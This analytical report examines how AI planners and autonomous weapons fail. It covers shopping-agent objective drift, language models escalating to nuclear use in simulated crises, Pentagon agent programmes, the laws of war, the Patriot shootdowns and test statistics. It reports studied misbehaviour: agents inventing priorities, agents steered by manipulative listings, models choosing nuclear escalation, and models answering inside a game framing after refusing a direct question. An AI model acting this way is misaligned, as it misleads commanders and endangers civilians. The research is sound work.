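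Language models can also misread an unusual instruction because it resembles a common one. Stadelmann and colleagues give the example of a riddle about a surgeon who cannot operate on a boy because the boy is the surgeon's son. In the usual version, the surgeon is the boy's mother. The version they describe stated that the surgeon was the father, but a language model still answered "mother". One wrong answer doesn't establish how often newer models make such mistakes, but a model used for mission planning could make a similar one. Most evacuation orders send wounded people to a hospital, so the model might misread an order to keep them away from one, perhaps because the building is on fire.

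### Priorities that nobody stated

A planner can also restate an instruction correctly and then pursue something else. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) found a form of this objective drift in civilian shopping agents, which are language models that operate a web browser. The researchers asked GPT-5.6-Sol, an OpenAI model, to buy products with two desirable qualities, such as a light laptop with a long battery life, but did not say which quality mattered more. They ran 50 purchases with the qualities in one order and 50 with the order reversed.

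Of the products it had inspected, the agent bought the one that was best on quality A in 45 of 50 runs when A was mentioned first, and the one that was best on quality B in 41 of 50 when B was mentioned first. The agent sometimes explained that the user wanted to prioritise the quality mentioned first, although the user had not said so.

An order to find "a quick, well-hidden route" has the same ambiguity. In the earlier evacuation example, route A is the fastest and route C is the best hidden. If the vehicle's planner behaved like the shopping agent, the order of two adjectives could raise the chance of detection from 0.05 to 0.40. The shopping results do not measure how often a military planner would do this. People tend to mention the most important thing first, so following the word order may sometimes be right. But the commander may not realise the software has made this choice. The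 commander can prevent it by ranking the objectives explicitly.

Li and colleagues were mainly interested in environments that favour some choices over others. They built nine imitation online marketplaces and gave agents 52 tasks, each with exactly one best product. Each marketplace had a neutral version and a version with common sales techniques, such as sponsored listings and fees that appear late. The products and the request were the same in both. Across five families of models, agents bought the best product in 78.6 per cent of runs in the neutral version and 17.3 per cent in the version with sales techniques.

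Prominence alone had a large effect. When the researchers moved one inferior product to a sponsored position near the top, the agent looked at it in all 60 runs, up from 45, and bought it in 48, up from none. Agents also tended to stop searching early. In 50 runs in marketplaces with 2,112 products and the sales techniques switched on, GPT-5.6-Sol never went beyond the first of 88 pages of results and never bought the best product. In the neutral version, it bought the best product in 90 per cent of runs.

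More reasoning helped with smaller catalogues. With the sales techniques switched on, GPT-5.6-Sol's success rate on the 20 tasks from the general retail marketplace rose from 51.7 per cent at its low reasoning setting to 90 per cent at its high setting. Li and colleagues also wrote a procedure that made the agent record the user's objective before browsing and check its decision before buying. In the large marketplaces, this raised GPT-5.6-Sol's success rate from 0 to 80 per cent. But a good procedure does not make up for a model that cannot follow it. Qwen3.5-27B, a smaller model, had a success rate of only 4.2 per cent with the procedure on the tasks it was tested on.

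A marketplace is reasonably comparable to a military database in one respect, because both determine what an agent sees first. In a military database, old reports may appear above new ones, or an opponent may flood the system with decoys. But the sales techniques were not designed to deceive a military planner, so the 17.3 per cent figure doesn't predict how such a planner would perform.

Goal-shift benchmarks test the opposite ability, which is changing the objective when someone with authority asks. In *AgentChangeBench* (2025), simulated customers change their minds partway through a conversation, and the benchmark measures whether the agent recovers and how long it takes. On airline bookings, OpenAI's GPT-4o recovered after 92.2 per cent of changes and a Google Gemini model after 48.6 per cent, though both models are now old. The test is easier than the military problem in one way, because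 the customer announces the change, whereas a vehicle without a communications link may have to infer that its mission has lapsed.

### Right once and right every time

An agent that answers correctly on one try may answer differently on the next. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that people find easy, built from ones that some model had already got wrong. The five best models answered 96 to 98 per cent correctly on a single try. When the test required correct answers on repeated tries and on close variants of each question, the average fell to 86 per cent.

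These were general questions, chosen because they were likely to expose mistakes, so neither figure is an error rate for a military planner. The gap between them matters more. A mission involves many judgements, and one bad judgement can spoil the rest. If a planner makes 20 judgements and each has an independent 97 per cent chance of being right, it has only a 54 per cent chance of getting them all right. Stadelmann and colleagues similarly calculate that software inspecting an object in 30 separate images, with 95 per cent accuracy on each, has a 78.5 per cent chance of making at least one mistake.

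If the planner's mistakes were random, asking it the same question three times and taking the majority answer would cut a 3 per cent error rate to about 0.3 per cent. But if the model misreads the same photograph in the same way each time, all three answers will be wrong. Visual perception accounted for 73 per cent of wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text. Giving a vehicle's planner more time to reason may therefore do little about a kerb that its camera has missed, and a different sensor would be more useful.

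Cummings (*What Self-driving Car Operations Can Teach Us*, 2026) concludes that generative and agentic AI are "highly unsuitable" for weapons because they lack reliable reasoning, spatial awareness and the ability to check their own work. She favours strict rules and testing over outright bans. Her objection is strongest where the model's output directly controls a weapon, and weaker for planning an unarmed search, where other software can check a proposed route and a mistake may only waste time. But the checking software needs its own source of evidence, as the Pennsylvania team's map errors show.

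### Language models in simulated crises

In 2024, Rivera, Mukobi, Reuel and colleagues also tested how five language models, including versions of GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2, handle conflicts between states. In each simulation, one model controlled all eight fictional nations. Some simulations began peacefully, while others began with an invasion or a cyberattack. The researchers told the models that their actions would have real consequences, and another language model described the results of each day's actions.

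All five models escalated conflicts in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases one used nuclear weapons. These models are several generations old, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash in a simulated crisis between two nuclear powers. Each model played six games against each of the others and one against itself, making 21 games and 329 turns. On every turn, both sides assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and then secretly chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The options ranged from surrender to full nuclear war.

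Each model played a side 14 times, counting both sides of the game against itself. The last three rows of the table are out of those 14. A model's wins include only games against other models.

| | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins without a deadline | 6 of 6 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Wins with a deadline | 2 of 6 | 6 of 8 | 3 of 8 |
| Used battlefield nuclear weapons | 12 | 9 | 11 |
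| Threatened a strategic nuclear strike, or went further | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Reached full nuclear war | 0 | 2 | 1 |

At least one side used battlefield nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing. Opponents de-escalated after only 25 per cent of nuclear threats and attacks.

GPT-5.2 changed the most when it faced a deadline. On Payne's scale, where 1,000 is full nuclear war, the median of the highest level it reached in each game rose from 175 to 900. Against other models, it lost all four games without a deadline and won six of the eight with one. If those six wins had been spread at random across the twelve games, it would have lost all four games without a deadline only about 3 per cent of the time, so the difference is probably not just luck. But Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the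 effect of the deadline from that of the scenario, because the games with deadlines also used different scenarios.

The game's rules are one reason to be cautious about these results. Models won by gaining territory or knocking out the opponent, and a deadline removes any reason to protect a reputation for later turns. A desperate last move may therefore be good play, and may not be what the model would advise a real government to do. The instructions also assigned personalities and pressures, such as an unpredictable leader and a warning in one scenario that the opportunity might not come again, so some of what looks like a model's character could come from its role.

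Payne also included random accidents, which replaced a chosen action with a more aggressive one. The opponent could not tell that the action was accidental. Accidents occurred in 86 per cent of the games, and both of GPT-5.2's full nuclear wars resulted from them. GPT-5.2 had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and an expanded but limited nuclear campaign in the other. Some of the paper's footnotes nevertheless describe full nuclear war as GPT-5.2's choice.

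The online critique *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* focuses on how Payne designed and interpreted these accidents. The accidents could only make an action more aggressive, so they pushed the games towards escalation, and an opponent's deliberate response could escalate the games further. But accidents alone do not explain the main result, because the models often chose battlefield nuclear weapons deliberately.

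War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* notes that the study has more caveats than most headlines about it suggest. Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) quotes Payne calling the models "sanguine about crossing the nuclear threshold". His experiment had no human players for comparison, but he cites an earlier study by Lamparth and colleagues in which language models were significantly more aggressive than national security experts in a simulated US-China crisis.

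Two studies from August 2026 control the conditions more tightly. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) gives nine models the same nine-round history of a crisis, changing only the language of the text, and asks for the tenth move. Several models refused to answer when asked directly about launching a nuclear strike, but all nine answered when the same decision was a move in an academic game. A model's behaviour in a game may therefore not predict its advice outside one. Launching is also always the best move under this game's rules and ends the game at once, so a launch may show only that the model has understood the rules.

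*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) adds single sentences to otherwise comparable scenarios. For example, a sentence may describe a threat to national survival or mention the option of a tactical nuclear strike. This design could show whether such wording changes a model's choice, a test that Payne's games did not allow for deadlines.

None of these simulations involved a vehicle or a real military staff. Their most useful lesson for planning software is that a model's restraint in relaxed conditions may not last under time pressure. Testing a planner only on evacuations with hours to spare will not show a buyer what risks it recommends when a patient has 20 minutes to live.

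### What Agent Network may decide

The US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War (DOW), is already using language-model agents in military planning. According to MeriTalk, it unveiled a project called Agent Network on 25 June 2026, in which human-supervised agents will support operational planning, "predictive targeting" and decision-making. The official announcement, *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, describes agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds. The project builds on the Maven Smart System, Palantir's software for command and intelligence, and involves the company Lumbra.

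According to the announcement, Agent Network "does not autonomously select or strike targets" and commanders remain in charge of every decision. The Department of War's AI website describes a broad scope for the project, from campaign planning to carrying out the kill chain. Within that scope, agents have to decide which reports matter, how to reconcile conflicting reports, which options to present and how to describe them. A commander can reject an option that is presented but may never learn about one that the software left out. If the agents stopped searching as early as the shopping agents did, they could give the commander a list of acceptable options that omits a better one.

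Official statements about these systems emphasise speed. Cameron Stanley, who heads the Pentagon office that leads Agent Network, told a House subcommittee in May 2026 that Maven and a related data platform had compressed targeting timelines "from days into seconds" during Operation Epic Fury, the US campaign against Iran (Stanley, 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*). In the same statement, he said the time needed to coordinate targeting in the region had fallen from weeks to hours. These figures may refer to different steps, but neither measures how often the resulting options were right. The Agent Network announcement includes a promise of rigorous testing but no error rates.

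Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options 'within seconds'* (2026) reports a theoretical doubt from Vishal Sikka, a former chief technology officer of the software company SAP. A language model does a limited amount of computation for each word or part of a word it produces, and Sikka argues that it cannot reliably solve a problem that needs more. This limits quick answers, but a model can write out more intermediate steps or pass a calculation to ordinary software. Results in the smaller CAVEAT marketplaces were better with more reasoning, which is consistent with this. However, an agent that must answer within seconds has less time for either.

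A defence intelligence security official who does not work on Agent Network told Defense One that monitoring the performance of every agent is a major challenge. Stanley told the subcommittee that another Pentagon system, GenAI.mil, had already deployed more than 60,000 agents across the department.

Information about who is responsible has become harder to find. *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (Vincent, 2026) reports that Stanley's office was renamed the Super Intelligence Office after a presidential order to replace the term "artificial intelligence". Its existing programmes continue, but its website now lists only Stanley and his deputy. In November 2026, Pentagon spokespeople would not confirm who was running the Maven Smart System.

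## Decisions to use force when the situation has changed

A system that uses force can't treat its first attempt as a test, because nobody can reverse a death. An evacuation vehicle, by contrast, can turn round if it takes the wrong road, and a survey vehicle can run one more leg to test an explanation.

The facts behind a decision to attack can change between launch and impact. In the Lieber Institute's *Addressing Uncertainty in the Use of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025), Charles Trumbull, a law professor and former US State Department lawyer, gives the example of an autonomous weapon that circles over 100 square miles for 24 hours, looking for enemy tanks. It might find one on an open battlefield or in a city street full of civilians, and the commander who launched it may not know which. Some targets can also lose their military character. A tank remains a military object, but a bridge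 that carried enemy supplies at launch may be carrying only refugees a day later.

Trumbull also imagines a weapon that correctly identifies 99 per cent of armoured vehicles but mistakes one in ten school buses for an armoured vehicle. The danger to civilians depends on what the weapon encounters, and would rise if the enemy's vehicles withdrew after launch and buses arrived to evacuate a town.

| | Armoured vehicles met | Buses met | Expected strikes on buses | Share of all strikes |
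|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditions at launch | 50 | 10 | 1 | 2% |
| After the withdrawal | 5 | 50 | 5 | 50% |

A commander who accepted the weapon as described in the first row of the table has in effect launched the one described in the second row, even though the weapon is as accurate as its testers found and its sensors may detect nothing unfamiliar.

### What the law requires of an attacker

Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, is the main treaty on the conduct of attacks. The United States has not joined it, but Trumbull notes that the protocol's rules of distinction (limiting attacks to combatants and military objectives) and proportionality count as customary law.

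Under Article 50, an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Article 52 defines a military objective as an object that makes an effective contribution to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". If it is unclear whether a house, school or other normally civilian object is making such a contribution, the attacker must presume that it is not.

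Neither article specifies how much doubt triggers the presumption, and governments read them differently. When Britain joined the Protocol, it declared that the presumption about people applies only where substantial doubt remains, and does not override a commander's duty to protect troops. The Pentagon's law-of-war manual, as revised in 2023, tells commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

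Article 57 requires attackers to take precautions. The one most relevant to a changed situation is the duty to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military objective or has special protection, or that the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the military advantage.

| Duty | Article | How a change can defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Presume civilian status in doubt | 50 and 52 | The software reports high confidence in conditions it was not trained for |
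| Do everything feasible to verify the target | 57(2)(a) | The target moves or its use changes after the check |
| Choose means and methods that minimise harm to civilians | 57(2)(a) | Civilians arrive after the choice |
| Cancel or suspend the attack when the facts change | 57(2)(b) | Nobody is watching |

The Protocol does not specify to whom a change must become apparent. On a narrow reading, a commander who has lost contact with a weapon breaks no duty by failing to cancel the attack, because nothing has become apparent to anyone. That reading would give armed forces a reason to build weapons that nobody can monitor. A broader reading relies on another part of Article 57, which requires "constant care" to spare civilians throughout an operation. A commander would then need to have some way of noticing changes or set limits tight enough to make them unlikely. The broader reading fits the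 purpose of the rule better, but it can't require constant monitoring of every weapon, because the law permits artillery and nobody can recall a shell once it has been fired.

These duties apply to people, and Trumbull argues that nobody can delegate them to a machine. The person who launches the weapon must therefore judge whether the attack will remain lawful for as long as the weapon is active. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has proposed legal limits on how long, over what area and on what scale an autonomous weapon may operate. In the bus example, a one-hour limit would leave less time for the situation to change from the one in the table's first row to the one in the second.

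Trumbull does not think uncertainty makes these weapons unlawful. The law requires reasonable judgements made in good faith, not certainty, and circumstances can also change before a conventional long-range weapon strikes. For his hypothetical weapon, he suggests operating it at night, when a bus is unlikely to carry children, keeping it 500 feet from schools, and using a smaller munition in towns.

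These precautions would greatly reduce the risk in an ordinary week. But they rest on assumptions about how people behave, which changes in war. For example, buses may run at night because evacuation by day is too dangerous, and a bus on the road is no longer near a school. The limits would need an expiry time and a person responsible for checking that the assumptions still hold.

### The abstention threshold

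Decision theory offers a way to calculate how confident a system should be before it acts. Let p be the probability that a target is lawful. Count the harm of wrongly holding fire as 1 and the harm of wrongly engaging as R. Engaging then has an expected harm of (1 − p)R, and holding has an expected harm of p, so engaging is the less harmful choice only if

p > R/(R + 1)

If a wrongful engagement is 20 times worse than a wrongful hold, the system should abstain unless the probability that engaging is justified is at least 20/21, or just over 95 per cent.

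The formula requires the true probability, but a system has only its own estimate. Suppose a classifier was well calibrated in testing, but in new conditions it is right only 80 per cent of the time when it reports 97 per cent confidence.

| | If 97% is correct | If 80% is correct |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm of engaging | 0.6 | 4.0 |
| Expected harm of holding | 0.97 | 0.8 |
| Wrongful engagements per 100 | 3 | 20 |

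The system passes the test and engages, although engaging is now five times as harmful as holding. Raising the threshold to 98 per cent would stop it in this case, but no fixed margin is safe. Lehmann and colleagues tested overhead-image classifiers under heavy cloud and found that their overconfidence varied widely. A system therefore also needs evidence that current conditions resemble those in which its makers measured its calibration, and it should abstain if it lacks that evidence.

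The system often has a third option, which is to check first by asking a person or taking another look. Suppose that checking reliably settles the question, but that the delay and missed opportunity count as a loss of 0.3. Checking is then the best choice whenever p is between 30 and 98.5 per cent, so the threshold for engaging without checking rises from about 95 to 98.5 per cent.

If jamming cuts the link, the weapon cannot consult a human, and the formula returns the threshold to 95 per cent. A weapon using this formula would therefore need less confidence to attack once nobody could check its assessment. An opponent who can jam the link can often mislead the sensors too, which makes the reported confidence less trustworthy just then. This is a good reason to set the rule for lost contact in advance rather than let the weapon calculate it.

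Even accurate probabilities would not establish that an attack was lawful, because the Protocol does not specify how confident an attacker must be to resolve doubt. The value of R is also chosen, and a commander who badly wants a target destroyed could argue for a lower one. Setting R at 4 lowers the threshold to 80 per cent. The law lets an attacker weigh military advantage against incidental harm to civilians near a target, but it does not generally let an attacker weigh that advantage against doubt about whether the target is itself civilian. Britain's declaration, which makes an exception for the safety of troops, comes closest to allowing this.

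The probability may also describe the wrong thing. A classifier's 97 per cent confidence that a shape is an armoured vehicle does not indicate whether the vehicle is an ambulance, its crew is surrendering or a family is sheltering beside it. The law also applies to each attack separately, so a good average does not excuse a reckless attack.

The calculation is still useful because using any weapon carries some risk of error, and a stated threshold lets a commander and a lawyer see how much risk is being accepted. The result can be a reason to hold fire, but meeting the threshold does not authorize an attack.

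### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

Tucker (2026) points out in *The Pentagon's autonomy command should draw on lessons old and new* that the planned Autonomous Warfare Command has earlier experience to build on. One old lesson comes from the 2003 invasion of Iraq, when US Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen.

Patriot is a ground-based system that defends against aircraft and missiles. Its radar tracks objects in the air, and its computer classifies them by features such as speed, height and flight path. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must order each engagement. In automatic mode, the computer engages objects it has classified as threats unless an operator stops it.

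In the early hours of 23 March, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait after a mission when a nearby Patriot's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The Patriot crew saw a missile symbol heading straight for them. They sent the electronic challenge to which friendly aircraft reply automatically, and received no answer. They had about a minute to decide, and fired in self-defence, killing both men aboard the Tornado.

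The British board of inquiry found several causes:

- The classification rules were very broad. They covered the many anti-radiation missiles in use around the world, not just those Iraq might have, and the Tornado's ordinary descent met them.
- The Tornado's transponder, which should have answered the challenge, was probably not working, and its crew probably did not know. The battery had also not loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted type of challenge.
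- The battery was operating alone. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so it reached its headquarters only by radio through another battery and lacked the wider picture of the air traffic.
- The crew's training emphasised fast reactions and trust in the system. It covered generic threats, with little on recognising false alarms.
- The rules of engagement were not robust enough to stop a crew from firing at a friendly aircraft that the computer had classified as a missile.

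The board concluded that if the crew had waited, the Tornado's path would have changed and the computer would probably have reclassified it, which would have saved the aircraft. The crew's doctrine, however, was not to wait. A person made the final decision, but almost all of that person's information came from the computer or from an identification challenge that two separate faults had undermined.

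Two days later, an American F-16 pilot fired at a Patriot battery after the plane's instruments warned of a hostile radar. The missile damaged the battery's radar but hurt nobody.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 near Karbala and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The system had classified his aircraft as a ballistic missile. The operating mode mattered more this time. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that after the earlier incidents crews had been keeping their launchers on standby so that nothing would fire until a person acted. When a false missile track appeared, an officer ordered the launchers to be made ready. He meant to prepare for an engagement, but the system was in automatic mode and fired once the launchers were ready.

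In a 2005 summary of its review, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success because the system had engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened its defended areas and probably destroyed them all. But the board found that the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft performed poorly and that batteries had too little information about the wider air situation. It also found that the operating procedure was largely automatic, with crews trained to trust the software. Such a procedure suits heavy missile attacks, but the board recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

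Patriot's designers had expected many missiles, but its crews faced mostly friendly aircraft. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the main campaign, more than 4,500 for every missile that Patriot engaged. Two shootdowns are a tiny error rate relative to those sorties, but 2 of the 11 objects Patriot engaged, or 18 per cent, were friendly. As with novelty alarms, when threats are rare and harmless objects are common, a large share of engagements can be mistakes even if the classifier seldom errs.

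### The American stop-or-ask rule

Under the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, a weapon that can't complete an engagement within the intended time, area and other limits must stop or get input from an operator. Testing must show that a weapon follows this rule before the Pentagon fields it.

The directive's current wording dates from January 2023. The Pentagon had probably not replaced it by July 2026, when Tan was still calling for an update to the directive's definitions. The Pentagon can change the directive without a vote in Congress.

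The rule works best where the limits are easy to measure. A weapon can check a clock against a time limit, and its position against a boundary if its navigation is sound. The commander's intentions are much harder to check. If the commander meant to strike a military convoy and a column of refugees has taken its place, the weapon can attack the refugees while staying within its time and area limits. It will stop or request operator input only if it can detect that the target has changed.

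Neither shootdown in 2003 would necessarily have triggered the rule. In each case, the computer had classified the target as an approaching missile, and the battery could engage it as planned. The officer near Karbala did not intend to fire, but the system had a record only of its mode setting and the state of its launchers. The rule therefore protects only against failures that a system can recognise. For other failures, a commander has to rely on limits set in advance or on a person with independent information.

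Ending an engagement is usually simple before launch, but doing so afterwards may require a way to divert or disable the weapon and a safe place for it to come down.

### Whether machines should engage under uncertainty

Supporters can point out that waiting for a person to decide is sometimes fatal. A ship under missile attack may have seconds to respond, and a rule that requires a considered human decision would in practice prevent it from defending itself. People also make mistakes under pressure. In 1988 the crew of the American cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. Crew members had reported that the aircraft was descending towards them, but the ship's data showed it climbing. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that a machine could hold fire for longer than a frightened soldier, because it doesn't have to protect itself.

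Autonomy might even help when the situation changes after a weapon is fired. A shell lands where the gunner aimed it, whatever has happened since, but a weapon that rechecks the target just before impact could turn away if a bus had driven up. On this argument, autonomous weapons should be compared with the weapons that armies would otherwise use, some of which can't detect changes at all.

The most serious objection is that the machine's judgement becomes less reliable in exactly the conditions where it would have to replace a person's. If it looks again with the same sensors and classifier, it may repeat its first mistake with the same confidence. Every copy of a program also has the same fault, while human errors tend to differ from crew to crew, so a hundred weapons could all make the same mistake before anyone understood it.

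It is also hard to tell from sensor data whether a person is surrendering or wounded, or whether someone carrying a rifle is a fighter or a farmer guarding sheep. Some critics would object even to a machine that made these distinctions correctly. An ICRC expert said that weapons which target people reduce human life to "data, algorithm, sensor and machine operations", according to JURIST's *Autonomous weapons prompt renewed push for binding global rules* (2026).

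The case for letting machines decide when to fire is convincing for missile defence over a small area and for a short time, because the targets are objects, delay is deadly and little can change. Even there, Patriot batteries have shot down friendly aircraft. The case is weakest for weapons that search for people over a wide area for hours, because holding fire is usually less dangerous and both the people present and their legal status can change. A last-second abort is worth adding to weapons whose targets a person has already chosen, but it does not justify letting the weapon choose unless tests show that the abort works in conditions its designers did not select.

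### The 2026 review conference

States have discussed these questions for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a UN treaty with 128 members that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Its members decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. The UN General Assembly, which votes by majority, adopted a resolution on autonomous weapons in December 2025 by 164 votes to 6, with 7 abstentions (UN General Assembly, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, 2025).

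The convention's expert group agreed on a report in early September 2026. According to a UN transcript, the report set out elements of a possible instrument without deciding whether that instrument would be binding. In a working paper on the draft, the ICRC (2026) said that the elements captured much of the group's discussion, but that a binding instrument would need several critical additions. The UN and the ICRC wanted a treaty to ban autonomous weapons that target people and those whose effects the operator can't predict. According to JURIST, the second ban would include weapons that become unpredictable during use. It would therefore directly affect systems that change their behaviour after a commander has approved them.

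The review conference met in Geneva in November. Stop Killer Robots' *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons* gives the campaign's count at the halfway point, but according to Jurist, some of the 98 were only open to negotiating one. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama led the push for a binding protocol. They and most other participants argued that the existing laws of war were not written with automated targeting decisions in mind. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that existing law already covered the technology.

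Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes how a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028 was weakened. He favours a treaty, and his account relies partly on what delegates told him about closed meetings. The proposal began the week with majority support. By Friday it had become a "framework protocol", which hardly anyone could explain, and later an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At about two on Saturday morning, the draft still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both parts. By half past three, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the prohibitions and restrictions had been removed.

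The conference gave the expert group two years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument by consensus. States will then decide whether to make it a binding protocol or a voluntary framework. The Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador chaired the conference, called this outcome a significant step forward (Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules. Both reactions are defensible, because the group now has the task of drafting an instrument, which it did not have before, but the states that blocked a treaty mandate this time can also block a treaty in 2028.

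Løvold concludes that states that want binding rules will have to pursue them elsewhere. Supporters of bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions did this when they left the same forum and concluded their own treaties in 1997 and 2008. They got stronger rules sooner, but the United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. A treaty on autonomous weapons made the same way might at first bind few of the countries building the most advanced ones.

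## Testing for conditions nobody listed

A commander who fields an autonomous system needs to know how often it will fail, whatever rules states agree on. Most of the evidence about failure rates comes from tests, which can only sample the conditions the system will meet.

### What a clean record proves

Suppose the search boat completes n test missions without a failure. If its true failure rate is p and the missions are independent, the chance of such a clean record is (1 − p)ⁿ. Testers usually rule out any rate that would give a clean record less than a 5 per cent chance. The highest rate left, called the 95 per cent upper bound, is

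p ≈ 3/n

| Clean missions | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures at that rate in 10,000 missions |
|---|---|---|
| 300 | 1% | 100 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 30 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10 |
| 30,000 | 0.01% | 1 |

A single failure raises the bound from about 3/n to about 4.7/n. If engineers then change the software, the earlier missions tested a different system, so strictly the count starts again.

*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (Zhao, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, 2025) applies older work on software reliability to self-driving cars. The calculation requires testers to draw missions at random from the operational profile, the mix of conditions that the system will meet in use. A thousand summer missions without a failure therefore set no bound on the failure rate in winter. The missions must also be independent. If the 1,000 missions took place over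 50 days, and the weather made each day's missions all succeed or all fail, they would count as only 50 missions, and the bound would be about 6 per cent.

Testers who have other evidence, such as the record of a similar boat, can combine it with the test results and may need fewer missions. The accuracy of the estimate then depends on how well they judge the similarity between the two boats.

### The condition that never came up

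Suppose the boat meets drifting fishing nets in 1 mission in 500 and always fails when it does. The chance that no net appears in 300 test missions is 0.998³⁰⁰, or about 55 per cent. The testers would then report no failures and an upper bound of 1 per cent on the failure rate. Their statistics would be correct, because the true rate of 0.2 per cent is within that bound. But a fleet that carries out 10,000 missions will meet nets about 20 times and fail each time.

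The testers would need about 1,500 missions for a 95 per cent chance of meeting a net at least once. If the boat failed in only one in ten encounters with nets, they would need about 15,000 missions for the same chance of seeing a failure.

Zhao and colleagues also calculate the average failure rate that remains after t random tests, if engineers fully repair a fault whenever a test reveals it. For a single fault that causes failures at rate q, it is

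q(1 − q)ᵗ

If nets appear in 1 mission in 500 and testers run 300 tests, the expected rate of failures caused by nets is 0.11 per cent, or 11 in 10,000 missions. This is an average across fleets whose testers met a net, which have no such failures, and fleets whose testers didn't, which have about 20.

Testers can use their records to estimate roughly how much they have missed. A method developed by Alan Turing and I. J. Good estimates the chance that the next mission brings a new kind of condition by dividing the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of missions. If 12 kinds of unusual condition each appeared once in 300 missions, that chance is about 12/300, or 4 per cent. The estimate covers only conditions that the testers would recognise as unusual, and it assumes that the next mission comes from the same operational profile.

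### Choosing the tests

Testers can look for failures deliberately, often by dividing the possible conditions into categories and testing each one. Suppose there are 20 categories and the testers run 15 tests in each, again 300 in all. If drifting nets are one of the categories, the testers are certain to find the fault, whereas 300 random missions would have only a 45 per cent chance of revealing it.

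But suppose the fault lies in ordinary daylight searches, which make up half of all missions, and affects 1 in 250 of them. The overall failure rate is still 1 in 500, so random missions still have a 45 per cent chance of finding it, but the 15 daylight tests have only about a 6 per cent chance. Zhao and colleagues conclude that neither approach is always better. Choosing categories also helps only if somebody thought to include nets as one of them.

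Finding more faults doesn't necessarily make a system much safer. Zhao and colleagues cite a study of large IBM systems in which more than 60 per cent of the faults would each cause a failure only about once in 5,000 years of operation. Repairing them would hardly change the failure rate in ordinary use. Some would still be worth repairing in war, because an opponent may be able to trigger them at will.

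Testers use combinatorial designs to find faults that appear only when certain conditions coincide. Suppose they vary the sea state, visibility, radio link and traffic, with three settings for each. There are 81 combinations, but nine well-chosen tests include every possible pair of settings. Those tests would therefore catch a fault that always appears in fog with a broken link. The nine tests include only 36 of the 108 possible combinations of three settings, so they could easily miss a fault that also requires heavy traffic.

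The case for testing pairs rests on evidence that most software failures have simple triggers. In 2004, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo reported that one or two conditions were enough to trigger 93 per cent of the failures in a NASA database system. Richard, Frase and colleagues write in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) that it is unknown whether this holds for teams of AI agents. Combinatorial designs also cover only the factors on the testers' list, so if the list omits salt on the camera lens, the nine tests will include it only by accident.

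### Adaptive stress testing

Adaptive stress testing uses a learning algorithm to search for failures in a simulator. At each step, the algorithm chooses a disturbance, such as a gust of wind or another vessel's turn. It tries to maximise

Σ log p(xₜ) + (a bonus if the system fails, or −d if it does not)

where p(xₜ) is the probability of the disturbance at step t, and d is how far the system stayed from failing, such as the closest distance between two aircraft. The first term favours likely disturbances, because almost any vehicle will crash if everything around it behaves absurdly.

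In *Adaptive Stress Testing*, Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) applied the method to a prototype of ACAS X, a system that tells pilots to climb or descend to avoid other aircraft. They searched for near-collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically, and found them in 18 of 100 encounters between two aircraft and 25 of 100 between three. In a separate comparison using two-aircraft encounters, random sampling found none in the same computing time.

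One type of failure involved three aircraft that each received conflicting messages from the other two. The system told all three to follow the same climb rate, so they drew closer without separating in height. The developers already knew of this problem, which is some evidence that the method finds real faults. But the 18 and 25 per cent figures are not accident rates, because the researchers started with encounters that were likely to become dangerous, and most of the failures they describe required very unusual flying.

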